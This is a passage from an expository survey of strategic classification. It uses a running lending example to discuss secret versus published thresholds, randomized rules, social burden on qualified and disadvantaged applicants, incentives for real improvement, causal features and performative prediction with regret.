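| A threshold 0.01 too high | 24% | 1% |

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and applicants believe it is 0.74. Everyone who raises their score stops at 0.74, and the lender refuses them all, including every qualified applicant who started below 0.74. If they believe it is 0.76, they overshoot slightly and get their loans, so an unsure applicant would be wise to aim high. However, those who start between 0.50 and 0.51 get no loan, because they think the threshold is out of reach and don't try.

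With a threshold of 0.5, the same ignorance helps the lender, because the applicants who fall short are unqualified. So secrecy can protect a lender that hasn't adjusted its threshold for gaming, but a lender that has raised its threshold needs qualified applicants to know how high it is.

Ghalme and colleagues give a general condition for a positive price. Let $E$ be the set of subjects whom the classifier would accept if they knew the rule but refuses when they have to guess. Nobody is affected the other way round, since anyone who gets in by guessing could also have got in by knowing. The price of opacity is positive whenever

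$$\Pr(E) > 2\,e(f, f).$$

Secrecy adds an error for each qualified member of $E$ and removes one for each unqualified member. The published rule would have wrongly accepted the unqualified members, so their share of the population is at most $e(f,f)$. If $E$'s share of the population is more than $2e(f,f)$, more than half of its members must be qualified, so secrecy adds more errors than it removes.

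In a simulation with normally distributed scores, keeping the rule secret raised the decision maker's error rate by about 50 percentage points when subjects saw only a few past cases. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around a hundred, even though their estimates of the rule were almost exact by then.

Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, with six features that borrowers could change. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm. When borrowers knew the lender's rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unaltered data. When they had to guess the rule from small samples of past cases, the error was about 9 points higher, and it was still about 4 points higher when each borrower saw 4,096 cases. The borrowers' responses were simulated, and the "correct" labels were Prosper's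 risk scores, not records of who repaid.

Secrecy harmed borrowers with little information the most. When borrowers had only small samples to learn from, about half of the qualified borrowers whom the published rule would have accepted were refused. The site's records also included a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate borrowers who learned from their contacts. One would have received a loan if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her features and was refused too.

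These losses arise because the lender assumes that borrowers know the rule. If the lender could predict their wrong guesses, it could allow for them, and Ghalme and colleagues extend the learning guarantees for strategic classification to this case. But hiding the rule makes the guesses harder to predict.

### Telling applicants part of the rule

Many institutions reveal only part of their rule. The formula for the FICO credit score is secret, for example, but the score's general make-up is public. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a decision maker should reveal. In its model, subjects start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use. The decision maker then announces a set of rules that must include the real one. Subjects discard the rules outside the set and choose the features that maximize their chance of acceptance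 minus the cost of changing their features.

Suppose the lender is stuck with a threshold of 0.6, and applicants think every threshold from 0.55 to 0.85 equally likely.

| What the lender reveals | What applicants do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody moves | 10% |
| "The threshold is between 0.6 and 0.75" | Those between 0.5 and 0.75 move to 0.75 | 0 |
| "The threshold is 0.6" | Those between 0.35 and 0.6 move to 0.6 | 15% |

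If the lender reveals nothing, a rise of 0.01 costs an applicant 0.04 and adds at most 0.033 to their apparent chance, so it is not worth making. Once the range has narrowed, the same rise adds 0.067, and anyone who moves at all goes to the top of the range, which is worth the cost only for qualified applicants.

Cohen and colleagues derive the best range to announce when beliefs are uniform, as they are here, and prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs. A lender free to change its threshold would not need to announce a range, because it could set its threshold to 0.75 and publish it to get the same result.

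The trick also depends on leaving people with false ideas. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 2, applicants above 1.9 are qualified, and a rise costs 1 per unit. The real threshold is 2, but applicants think it is 1.8 with 90% probability. If the decision maker publishes the threshold, 55% of its decisions are correct. If it leaves their beliefs alone, all of them are. Everyone between 0.9 and 1.8, which is 45% of the population, pays to reach 1.8 and is refused. Only those above 1.9 find it worth paying a little more to be certain. The decision maker has told no lies, but this could hardly last once the refused applicants compared notes. (The 55% is also a low standard, since refusing everybody would be correct 95% of the time.)

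Whether to publish a threshold or keep it secret depends partly on which mistakes matter more. Cohen and colleagues show that, if the threshold is at least as high as the true standard, publishing it minimises wrongful refusals. Keeping it secret never leads to more wrongful acceptances than publishing it. A spam filter's operator who mainly wants to stop spam therefore has reason to keep the threshold secret, while a benefits office that mainly wants to reach everyone eligible has reason to publish it.

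Companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a formula from competitors, but the law often requires some explanation. American lenders must tell applicants the main reasons they were refused, and European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Neither rule normally requires a lender to publish its whole formula. An applicant who learns that her card balances were too high still has to guess how far to reduce them.

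### Why attackers push the defender to mix

As with patrols, a defender can publish a random rule and keep only each draw secret. Dritsoula and colleagues show why a defender may have no good alternative. In their game, an attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards. An attacker who is caught keeps the reward but receives a fixed penalty. The defender wants to catch attackers but is also penalized for false alarms about ordinary users.

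If the defender flags everything above a fixed level of reward, the attacker will stay just below it. The defender then does better by lowering the level, and the attacker moves down again, until there are so many false alarms that the defender wants to raise it. In most cases of interest, no fixed rule is an equilibrium.

The defender can stop the chase by catching stronger attacks more often, so that the higher expected penalty exactly cancels their extra reward. If three attacks bring rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is 4, the defender could ignore the weakest, catch the middle one a quarter of the time and catch the strongest half of the time. Each attack is then worth 1 to the attacker. To do this, the defender flags the two stronger attacks with probability ¼, only the strongest with probability ¼, and nothing otherwise.

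Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only a random choice among such thresholds. With 20 possible patterns of behaviour, there are more than a million classifiers, but the defender needs to consider only 21. They say the model suits publishers of fake news or malicious apps, who profit until somebody removes what they published, but not a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it.

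A random choice can also help an image classifier. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two networks, but no single alteration fools both. If the operator tosses a coin to pick the network after the image arrives, each attack succeeds only half the time. The defence weakens quickly if the attacker can try again, since five independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. It achieves nothing if one alteration fools both networks.

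### A lottery for loans

The lender can discourage gaming in the same way. After an applicant has presented a score, it draws a threshold at random between 0.375 and 0.625. The chance of acceptance for a presented score $x'$ in that range is then

$$P(x') = 4\,(x' - 0.375).$$

The chance rises from 0 at 0.375 to 1 at 0.625. Moving up by 0.01 adds 0.04 to the chance and costs 0.04, so nobody gains by moving.

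One applicant in eight is unqualified but scores above 0.375, and the lender accepts a quarter of them on average. Another eighth of applicants are qualified and score between 0.5 and 0.625, and the lender refuses a quarter of them on average. The error is therefore 6.25%, and the lender refuses one qualified applicant in sixteen by chance. This is the lowest error possible for a rule that gives applicants no reason to change their scores, because under such a rule the chance of acceptance cannot rise faster than 4 per unit of score. If applicants could see the draw before choosing their scores, the error would return to 25%.

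The published threshold of 0.75 made no errors, so on accuracy alone the lottery is a poor choice here. But under certain conditions a random classifier can be more accurate than any deterministic one, as Geary and Gouk (2025) prove in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. They also prove that the best random classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, which follows because a deterministic rule is a lottery whose chances are all 0 or 1.

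A lottery can beat the best fixed rule when scores have a ceiling. Suppose only applicants above 0.85 are qualified. The lender would like to set the threshold at 1.10, but scores stop at 1. The best fixed rule accepts only a perfect score, which everyone above 0.75 will raise their scores to reach, so its error is 10%. If a perfect score brings only a 60% chance of a loan, nobody will spend more than 0.6 to reach it, and only applicants above 0.85 will try. All the loans then go to qualified people. The lender still refuses 40% of the qualified, who are 15% of the population, so the error is 6%.

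According to Podimata, Braverman and Garg (2020) were the first to point out, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, that the most accurate rule may have to be random. They also show that randomness can improve efficiency, and the original lending example suggests why. With the threshold at 0.75, an applicant who starts at 0.55 pays 0.80 to get a loan worth 1, which leaves her with 0.20. In the lottery she pays nothing and has a 70% chance of the loan, which is worth 0.70 to her on average. Every qualified applicant who starts below 0.75 does better on average in the lottery, and those above 0.75 do equally well either way. The lender does worse in the lottery because it makes bad loans and loses customers.

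That gives the lender a reason to cheat. Since nobody alters their score under the lottery, the lender could secretly go back to a threshold of 0.5 and make no mistakes until applicants noticed and began gaming again. Like the other commitments described earlier, the lottery needs something to hold the lender to it.

An imprecise score can solve this problem. Suppose the lender's measurement is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.125 to 0.125, and the lender accepts everyone who measures 0.5 or above. Each applicant then has the same chance of acceptance as in the lottery. The lender cannot see the exact scores, so it has no better rule to switch to as long as applicants leave their scores unchanged. The imprecise score also leads to better decisions than exact scores with a published threshold of 0.5, which gave an error of 25%. Podimata reports a similar result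 from Braverman and Garg, in which noisier features can improve both accuracy and fairness between groups.

### Refusing people by chance

A random patrol is easier to accept than a random loan refusal. A driver who meets a checkpoint loses a few minutes, and the draw decides only whom the police search, whereas the lottery decides who gets the loan. If one applicant has a score of 0.55 and another has 0.45, there is a 9% chance that the lender refuses the first, who would repay, and accepts the second, who would not. Podimata warns that random rules can be legally problematic, and a lender that has to give reasons would have to tell some applicants that they were refused by chance.

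Imprecise scores have the same effect, though, and few people object to an exam because a candidate might have done better on another day. The qualified applicant at 0.55 might also prefer a 70% chance of a free loan to a certain loan that costs her most of its value. If she knows the odds in advance, the lender can defend the lottery as a better deal for her than the higher threshold. A lender that uses a lottery only to avoid the work of finding a better rule can't make this defence.

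The lender would also have to stop people from drawing twice. An unqualified applicant at 0.45 has a 30% chance of a loan from one lender, but an 83% chance of getting at least one loan from five lenders that draw independently. Unlike a patrol, which can make a fresh draw every morning, a lender has to keep each applicant's first draw, and any other lender the applicant could turn to has to use the same one.

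## Gaming, real improvement and the cost to honest subjects

The operator of a spam filter need not care how much the filter burdens spammers. A lender must care about the burden on its applicants, because half of them will repay and deserve the loan. The threshold of 0.75 produced no errors, but many qualified applicants had to spend resources to reach it, only because unqualified applicants would imitate them if the threshold were lower.

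The security analogy also fails when subjects respond in ways that make them better qualified. A disguised advertisement is still spam, but a student who studies for an admissions test may become a better student.

### What a higher threshold costs qualified subjects

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the cost to qualified subjects by the *social burden*, the expected cost that they must pay for acceptance:

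$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right].$$

The minimum is the lowest cost at which a subject with features $x$ could reach features that $f$ accepts. The average covers all qualified subjects, including those who would give up because the cost is too high.

In the lending example, a threshold $t$ between 0.5 and 0.75 has a social burden of $4(t-0.5)^2$.

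| Threshold | Error | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.625 | 12.5% | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

At 0.75, half of the qualified applicants already score high enough and bear no burden, while the other half bear a burden of 0.50 on average. The lender can remove half of its errors while keeping the overall burden on qualified applicants fairly low, but removing the rest makes that overall burden four times as large.

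Milli and colleagues prove that there is such a trade-off whenever it costs more to reach features that indicate a higher chance of being qualified, and nothing to move to features that indicate a lower one. As under a separable cost, every rule then works like a threshold on a single number, which here is the chance of being qualified. Starting from the threshold that would be best if nobody responded, the institution can gain accuracy only by raising the threshold, which raises the cost for qualified subjects below it. The most accurate rule, which Hardt and colleagues looked for, therefore puts a higher burden on qualified subjects than any other threshold worth considering.

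An institution can choose something in between. Milli and colleagues suggest that a university might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test adds little to the accuracy of admissions. They also point out that Nash equilibria other than the most accurate rule impose a lower burden. In the lending example, every threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 is a Nash equilibrium strategy, because at least half of the applicants who gather at the threshold are qualified, so the lender has no reason to refuse them.

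### When one group pays more

Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have the same distribution of scores. Raising a score costs 4 per unit in group A and 8 per unit in group B, so members of B will raise their scores by at most 0.125. With a threshold of 0.75, members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.625 don't try to reach it, and so a quarter of B's qualified members are rejected.

The social burden is 0.50 for group B and 0.25 for group A. Actual spending would give the opposite impression. Qualified members of B spend only 0.125 on average, less than those of A, because those who would have had to spend the most have given up.

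Milli and colleagues call the difference between the two burdens the *social gap* and prove that, if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the gap never shrinks as the threshold rises. A gap can also arise when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have worse features. For example, grammatical errors in a job application may signal carelessness, but a careful applicant who is not a native speaker makes them too.

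Milli and colleagues illustrate the gap with 301,536 American credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If every point costs the same amount $\alpha$, raising the threshold by one point widens the gap by roughly $\alpha$ times the difference between the share of Black repayers who score below the threshold and the share of white repayers who do. The gap therefore grows as the threshold rises. It grows faster if a point costs Black borrowers more, which is plausible because lower wages make it harder to pay off debt. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed the costs and did not observe any borrower's response. Their calculation is therefore good evidence about which group would bear more of the burden, but much weaker evidence about how large the burden is.

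*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also studied unequal costs. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of its results, the most accurate rule wrongly refuses only members of the disadvantaged group and wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged one. The same happens in the lending example, where any threshold between 0.625 and 0.75 has an error of 6.25%, made up of unqualified members of A who get loans and qualified members of B who don't. Lowering the threshold within this range reduces wrongful refusals in B but adds equally many bad loans in A.

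Hu and co-authors also found that a subsidy for the disadvantaged group can make everyone worse off. To see how applicants can lose, suppose group B makes up 60% of them. The lender then makes the fewest errors with a threshold of 0.625, which all qualified members of B can reach. If a subsidy halves B's costs, both groups can raise their scores equally far, and the lender's best threshold rises to 0.75. A member of B who starts at 0.60 would pay 0.20 to reach the threshold without the subsidy and 0.60 with it. The lender no longer makes any errors, but no applicant in either group gains and many lose.

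### Counting manipulation as an error

Social burden adds up costs, while the *strategic loss* that Lechner and Urner introduced in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) counts people. As mentioned earlier, it also penalises a rule for everyone who can be accepted only by misreporting.

In group A, which has the costs from the original example, the strategic loss is 25% at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. In group B, the loss is 12.5% for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.625, and it rises to 25% at 0.75. With two equal groups, all thresholds between 0.625 and 0.75 are equally accurate for the lender, but 0.625 has the lowest strategic loss.

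However, the measure does not distinguish an applicant who spends 0.04 on her score from one who spends 0.96, or wasted effort by an unqualified applicant from a burden on a qualified one.

### Which efforts a grading scheme can reward

So far, we have assumed that every change of features is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, drop this assumption and ask when a rule can lead people to choose useful effort over useless effort.

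Their main example is a student with limited time, who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score. The teacher chooses how much each score counts towards the grade.

| Weight of test and homework | Gain from an hour of studying | Cheating | Copying | What the student does |
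|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | cheats |
| 50% and 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | studies |
| 0 and 100% | 2 | 0 | 3 | copies |

Studying is the slowest way to raise either score, but it raises both, so the student will study if the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weights would get the student to study. The student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. At 3 points an hour, the same replacement takes 80 minutes, which is longer than the hour of studying.

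Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any number of actions and scores, an evaluator can induce a particular kind of effort exactly when no other mix of actions would produce scores at least as high in less time. They also show that if some rule that rewards higher scores can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too, and they give a fast method for finding the weights. The theorem requires that a better performance can always raise the result, so it applies to grades but not to pass marks, which give a student who has already passed no reason to keep studying.

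The teacher also has to know how quickly each kind of effort raises each score, and which kinds are worth encouraging. Some responses are harmful without being gaming in the usual sense. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's discussion of a tool that assesses risk in the child welfare system. If the tool counts a family's past use of public services, parents may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high risk rating.

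### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

A teacher knows that studying leads to learning, but an employer may be much less sure which of an applicant's activities lead to skill. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule encourages improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants who contribute in order to get hired will be no better at the job for it. Both explanations can fit the same data on past applicants.

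Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule $f$ brings about as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \text{ after people respond to } f\right] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the quality that the decision maker cares about. A rule incentivises improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and they classify every other rule as incentivising gaming. This is a little harsh on a rule to which nobody responds at all. The average can also hide people who get worse.

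Whether a rule leads subjects to improve or only to game it depends on what causes the quality being judged and on how hard each way of changing the features is. A decision maker therefore can't settle the question just by checking whether the rule uses features that cause the quality. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet an exam can lead students to learn if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark.

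The main theorem is that anyone who could always design good incentives could also work out the direction of cause and effect. Suppose a procedure takes data and a cost function, and returns either a rule that incentivises improvement or the answer that none exists. Let $A$ and $B$ be two variables, such as contributions and skill, with a direct causal link whose direction is unknown. We can use the procedure to find the direction as follows.

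1. Treat $B$ as the quality to improve.
2. Choose a cost function under which people can change $A$ for nothing, while any other change costs more than a favourable decision is worth.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves $B$.
4. If $A$ causes $B$, some change to $A$ raises $B$ on average, so a suitable rule exists and the procedure must return one.
5. If $B$ causes $A$, no change to $A$ can affect $B$, so the procedure must answer that no rule exists.

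The answer therefore reveals the direction of the link. Repeating these steps for every link in a network of variables gives all the directions, which is generally impossible from observational data alone. Step 4 assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Miller and colleagues prove this for a broad class of models, but it can fail, for example when a change helps some people exactly as much as it hurts others.

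They stress that good incentives are still possible despite the theorem. An employer could run an experiment to find out whether contributing to open-source projects builds skill. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for every cost function, while an employer has only one problem to solve and may already know enough about it. But an employer who relies only on correlations in old records is unlikely to get the incentives right except by luck.

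The same argument applies to costs. Milli and colleagues assumed that features indicating a better outcome cost more to reach. For this to mean that only real improvement is costly, the decision maker has to know which changes are real improvements before it can define the cost function.

Later work adds causal relationships to the learning problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) separates features that affect the outcome from features that are only correlated with it, so the learner has to predict both how people will change their features and how those changes will affect the outcome. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies which linear classifiers lead to desirable effort when one feature can affect another, and finds that these classifiers can be hard to compute even when everyone has complete information.

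What counts as desirable usually depends on who is judging. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the terms "gaming" and "improvement" often reflect the decision maker's moral judgement, and they cite Jenna Burrell and co-authors, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over a rule.

### A strategic lender that leaves borrowers better off

If a higher score reflects a real improvement, raising the threshold may help borrowers as well as the lender. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, work out when this happens.

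In a variant of the lending example, applicants can raise their scores only by saving money, which makes them better able to repay. Raising a score still costs 4 per unit. Half of the applicants have relatives who would help in a bad month, and these applicants repay if their score is at least 0.4. The others repay only if their score is at least 0.6. The lender can't see who has such relatives.

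A lender that expected applicants not to respond to the threshold might set it at 0.5. Everyone from 0.25 up would then get a loan, and 17.5% of all applicants would borrow and default. With a threshold of 0.6, everyone from 0.35 up saves enough to reach it, and they all repay. Applicants below 0.35 do not move and would not have repaid, so the lender makes no errors.

The rule also still works if applicants are willing to do more than the lender expected. If they could raise their scores by 0.35 instead of 0.25, more of them would reach 0.6, and they would repay too. When every rise was gaming, the threshold of 0.75 would have had an error of 10% after the same change. Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If hidden circumstances matter only within a limited range of the causal features, and people are willing to move far enough to leave it, some rule that uses only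 causal features makes no errors, however much further they are willing to move.

In their lending illustration, income affects repayment, while education is only correlated with it because both depend on social background. If a lender rewards education, applicants may acquire a qualification and then default anyway. But ignoring education discards some information about social background, which the lender cannot observe. When social background matters everywhere, a rule based on income alone makes errors, but its expected loss is bounded. A rule that also uses education and is trained on old data has no such bound.

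Whether applicants gain on average from the higher threshold depends on how much a default harms them. At the threshold of 0.6, 10% of the applicants lose a loan they would otherwise have had, and 17.5% avoid a default. Total spending on higher scores is the same as before. Applicants therefore gain on average if a default harms the borrower more than $0.10/0.175$, or about 0.57, times as much as a loan helps. However, half of those who lose a loan would have repaid it, and they are worse off even if applicants gain on average.

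Góis and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for the general case. They also show that, under fairly broad assumptions, if defaults cost borrowers nothing, borrowers are worse off when the institution becomes strategic. Their main experiments used synthetic data with one causal feature and one that was only correlated with the outcome. As people became willing to make larger changes, the most accurate classifier put less weight on the correlated feature and eventually ignored it. These results confirm the theory where its assumptions hold, but real lenders still have to find out which features are causal.

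### Tests in stages

The student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example studied because studying raised two scores at once. With a single score and a single decision, people choose the easiest way to raise the score, which is often gaming. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that a series of decisions can still make honest effort worthwhile.

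In their model, a person moves through levels that become harder and bring larger rewards. At each level, a classifier promotes the person, demotes them, or makes no decision if its confidence is too low. Both honest effort and gaming raise the score the classifier uses, but only the gain from honest effort lasts, and even that fades unless the person keeps making the effort.

In one of their simulations, a unit of honest effort costs 0.80, a unit of gaming costs 0.75, and people keep 90% of their real ability from one test to the next. Someone who games the test to get a score of 1 has to fake the whole score every time, at a cost of 0.75. Reaching the same score honestly costs 0.80 for the first test but only 0.08 for each later one, because only the lost tenth has to be replaced.

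Huang and colleagues compare a person who never games with one who never improves. If the steps between levels are small enough, the honest person spends most of the time near the top level, while the other's real ability falls to zero. Under a further limit on step size, the honest person also has the higher average payoff. This limit can be impossible to meet if gaming is far cheaper than improving or the rewards are very large. The simulation tested only a mild temptation to game, with gaming about 6% cheaper.

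The theorems also do not show what a person would choose. They compare two people who look only one step ahead, and anyone that short-sighted would always game if free to choose. Huang and colleagues used a learning algorithm to approximate the best long-term plan, and found that it could contain more honest effort than gaming, especially when the steps were small. For the decision maker, though, occasional honest effort may be worse than none. When people made honest efforts less than about 10% of the time, their occasional real progress took them to more levels at which they could game the classifiers, which became less accurate.

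*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies the related problem of setting targets that people can reach, to bring about as much real improvement as possible.

### Accuracy or welfare

When groups A and B were equally large, every threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 had the same error. A lender that cares only about accuracy is therefore indifferent between refusing qualified members of B and making bad loans to members of A.

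*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of accuracy as an aim. Maximising accuracy already amounts to maximising a kind of social welfare, in which every correct prediction is worth the same whoever receives it. Since no classifier can be right about everyone, the designer should ask who benefits most from a correct prediction. If $v$ is the value of a correct prediction to a person with features $x$ and label $y$, the aim becomes

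$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[v \cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The designer then has to find out $v$. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which the people in the training data bid for accuracy, revealing how much it is worth to each of them. It then trains a classifier to maximise the total value. Later users pay nothing, because the classifier has learned from the bids where accuracy is most valuable. One objection is that a rich person may bid more than a poor person even when the prediction matters less to the rich person.

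The formula also assumes that people want correct predictions. This is true of a patient who wants a diagnosis, but an unqualified loan applicant wants the lender to make a mistake, at least until the repayments are due. For lending, it makes more sense to weigh the harm from bad loans against the burden on qualified applicants. In the original example with a single group, suppose each bad loan does harm $L$, measured on the same scale as the value of a loan to an applicant. With a threshold $t$ between 0.5 and 0.75, the total cost per applicant is

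$$L\,(0.75 - t) + 2\,(t - 0.5)^2,$$

which is lowest at $t = 0.5 + L/4$ as long as $L$ is at most 1. If a bad loan does as much harm as a loan is worth, the lender should keep the threshold at 0.75. If it does half as much harm, the best threshold is 0.625.

A concern for welfare is therefore compatible with a strict rule when mistakes do enough harm. A lender can count its bad loans but has to guess how much a higher threshold harms its applicants, which is one argument for making accuracy the aim instead. But a lender that ignores this harm in effect assumes it is zero, which is almost certainly a worse guess than a rough estimate.

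## Repeated play: retraining and online learning

A lender that cannot estimate its applicants' costs in advance may still find a good threshold by trial and error. It can publish a rule, see how applicants respond, and update the rule with the new data. Whether this leads to the best threshold depends on what the lender compares at each update.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are later used on. Perdomo and co-authors, who introduced the framework in 2020, defined two goals for a decision maker in this position. As before, $D(f)$ is the distribution of cases that a rule $f$ produces. A rule $f_S$ is *performatively stable* if no other rule makes fewer errors on the cases that $f_S$ produces:

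$$\mathrm{Err}(f_S, D(f_S)) \le \mathrm{Err}(f, D(f_S)) \quad \text{for every } f.$$

A rule $f_O$ is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would make fewer errors on the cases which that other rule would produce:

$$\mathrm{Err}(f_O, D(f_O)) \le \mathrm{Err}(f, D(f)) \quad \text{for every } f.$$

If a decision maker's rule is stable, retraining gives it no reason to change the rule. But a different rule might still do better once people had responded to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. The decision maker only has to collect data under the current rule and refit, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every other rule.

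The basic framework also assumes that people respond to each rule as if it were the first. But their responses to earlier rules can persist. For example, parents who bought five hundred books because of last year's admissions rule may still own them when the new rule is published.

### When retraining settles down

A navigation system that forecasts the travel time on one road shows when retraining works. A longer forecast leads more drivers to avoid the road, which shortens the actual time. After each round, the system replaces its forecast $\theta$ with the average time from that round.

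| Average time after a forecast of $\theta$ minutes | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|
| $45 - 0.5\,\theta$ | 20, 35, 27.5, 31.3, 29.4, … |
| $60 - \theta$ | 20, 40, 20, 40, 20, … |
| $75 - 1.5\,\theta$ | 20, 45, 7.5, 63.8, … |

In all three cases a forecast of 30 minutes would come true, but retraining finds it only in the first, where drivers respond weakly. Perdomo and co-authors prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

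$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity* of the population, the most that the distribution of cases can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, and its slope changes by at most $\beta$ when the rule or the data change by one unit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. If the loss is half the squared error of a forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the drivers' response has to be smaller than one minute for each minute the forecast changes. The stable and optimal rules are also close together when the sensitivity is low.

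In the second row of the table, the system could have escaped the cycle by pooling the data from its last two rounds. The average of those data is 30, and a forecast of 30 comes true. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than is possible with standard retraining. The stable rule it reaches may still not be a good one.

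### A lender that stops at 0.625

In the lending example, every threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 is stable, and only 0.75 is optimal. (The convergence theorem does not apply, because the number of errors jumps instead of changing smoothly.)

Suppose a cautious lender starts with a threshold of 0.5 and considers raising it by 0.005 at a time. It takes each step only if the higher threshold would have made fewer errors on the last batch of applications. The applicants then see the new threshold and respond to it.

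| Current threshold | Error on the last batch | Error on that batch if the threshold had been 0.005 higher | Actual error after the step, once applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 25% | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| 0.550 | 20% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.600 | 15% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.625 | 12.5% | 13% | 12% |

At first the check is far too optimistic, because most of the unqualified applicants gathered at the threshold raise their scores a little further when it moves up. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the applicants gathered there are qualified. At 0.625 half of them are, and according to the check, another step would add more wrongful refusals than the number of bad loans it would prevent. The lender stops there, with an error of 12.5%.

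The check now overestimates the error at a threshold of 0.630, because it counts the qualified applicants at 0.625 as refused when they would raise their scores to 0.630. If the threshold had kept rising, the error would have kept falling by half a percentage point with every step, reaching zero at 0.75.

A lender that started at 0.75 might not stay there either. No applicant presents a score between 0.5 and 0.75, so every threshold in that gap makes no errors on the latest batch. If the lender's software picks the middle of the gap, as some methods do, the next threshold is 0.625 and the error returns to 12.5%. The gap then runs from 0.375 to 0.625, and picking its middle would return the threshold to 0.5.

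Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) observe in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that work on performative prediction had concentrated on stable rules, which can be far from optimal. They look for ways to directly minimise the error after people have responded to the rule.

### Two kinds of regret

In *online learning*, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner may change its rule after each. Researchers usually judge the learner by its *regret*, the number of errors it made beyond those of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. "The best fixed rule" can mean two things when subjects respond to the rule in use.

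Let $f_t$ be the rule in round $t$, let $r_t(f)$ be the features that the subject in that round would present to a rule $f$, and let $\ell$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Ordinary regret, which theorists call *external regret*, judges every rule on the features that subjects actually presented:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f_t, r_t(f_t)\big) - \min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f, r_t(f_t)\big).$$

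*Stackelberg regret* compares the learner with the best fixed rule, had subjects best-responded to that rule:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f_t, r_t(f_t)\big) - \min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(f, r_t(f)\big).$$

Ordinary regret and Stackelberg regret differ only in the last term. A lender that keeps its threshold at 0.625 for a thousand applicants makes about 125 errors. No other threshold would have done noticeably better on the scores those applicants presented, so the lender's ordinary regret is about zero. With a threshold of 0.75, applicants would have presented different scores and the lender would have made no errors, so its Stackelberg regret is about 125.

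*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) shows how a learner can keep Stackelberg regret low without knowing subjects' original features or manipulation costs, both of which may differ from one subject to the next. Each round, the learner publishes a linear classifier, sees the features the next subject presents, and then learns the correct label.

In their method, the learner tries slightly different rules and compares the losses after people have responded. In the lending example, a lender with a threshold of 0.625 could publish 0.635 to some batches of applicants and 0.615 to others. It would find errors of 11.5% and 13.5% respectively, and so learn that it should raise the threshold, even without knowing why the error falls.

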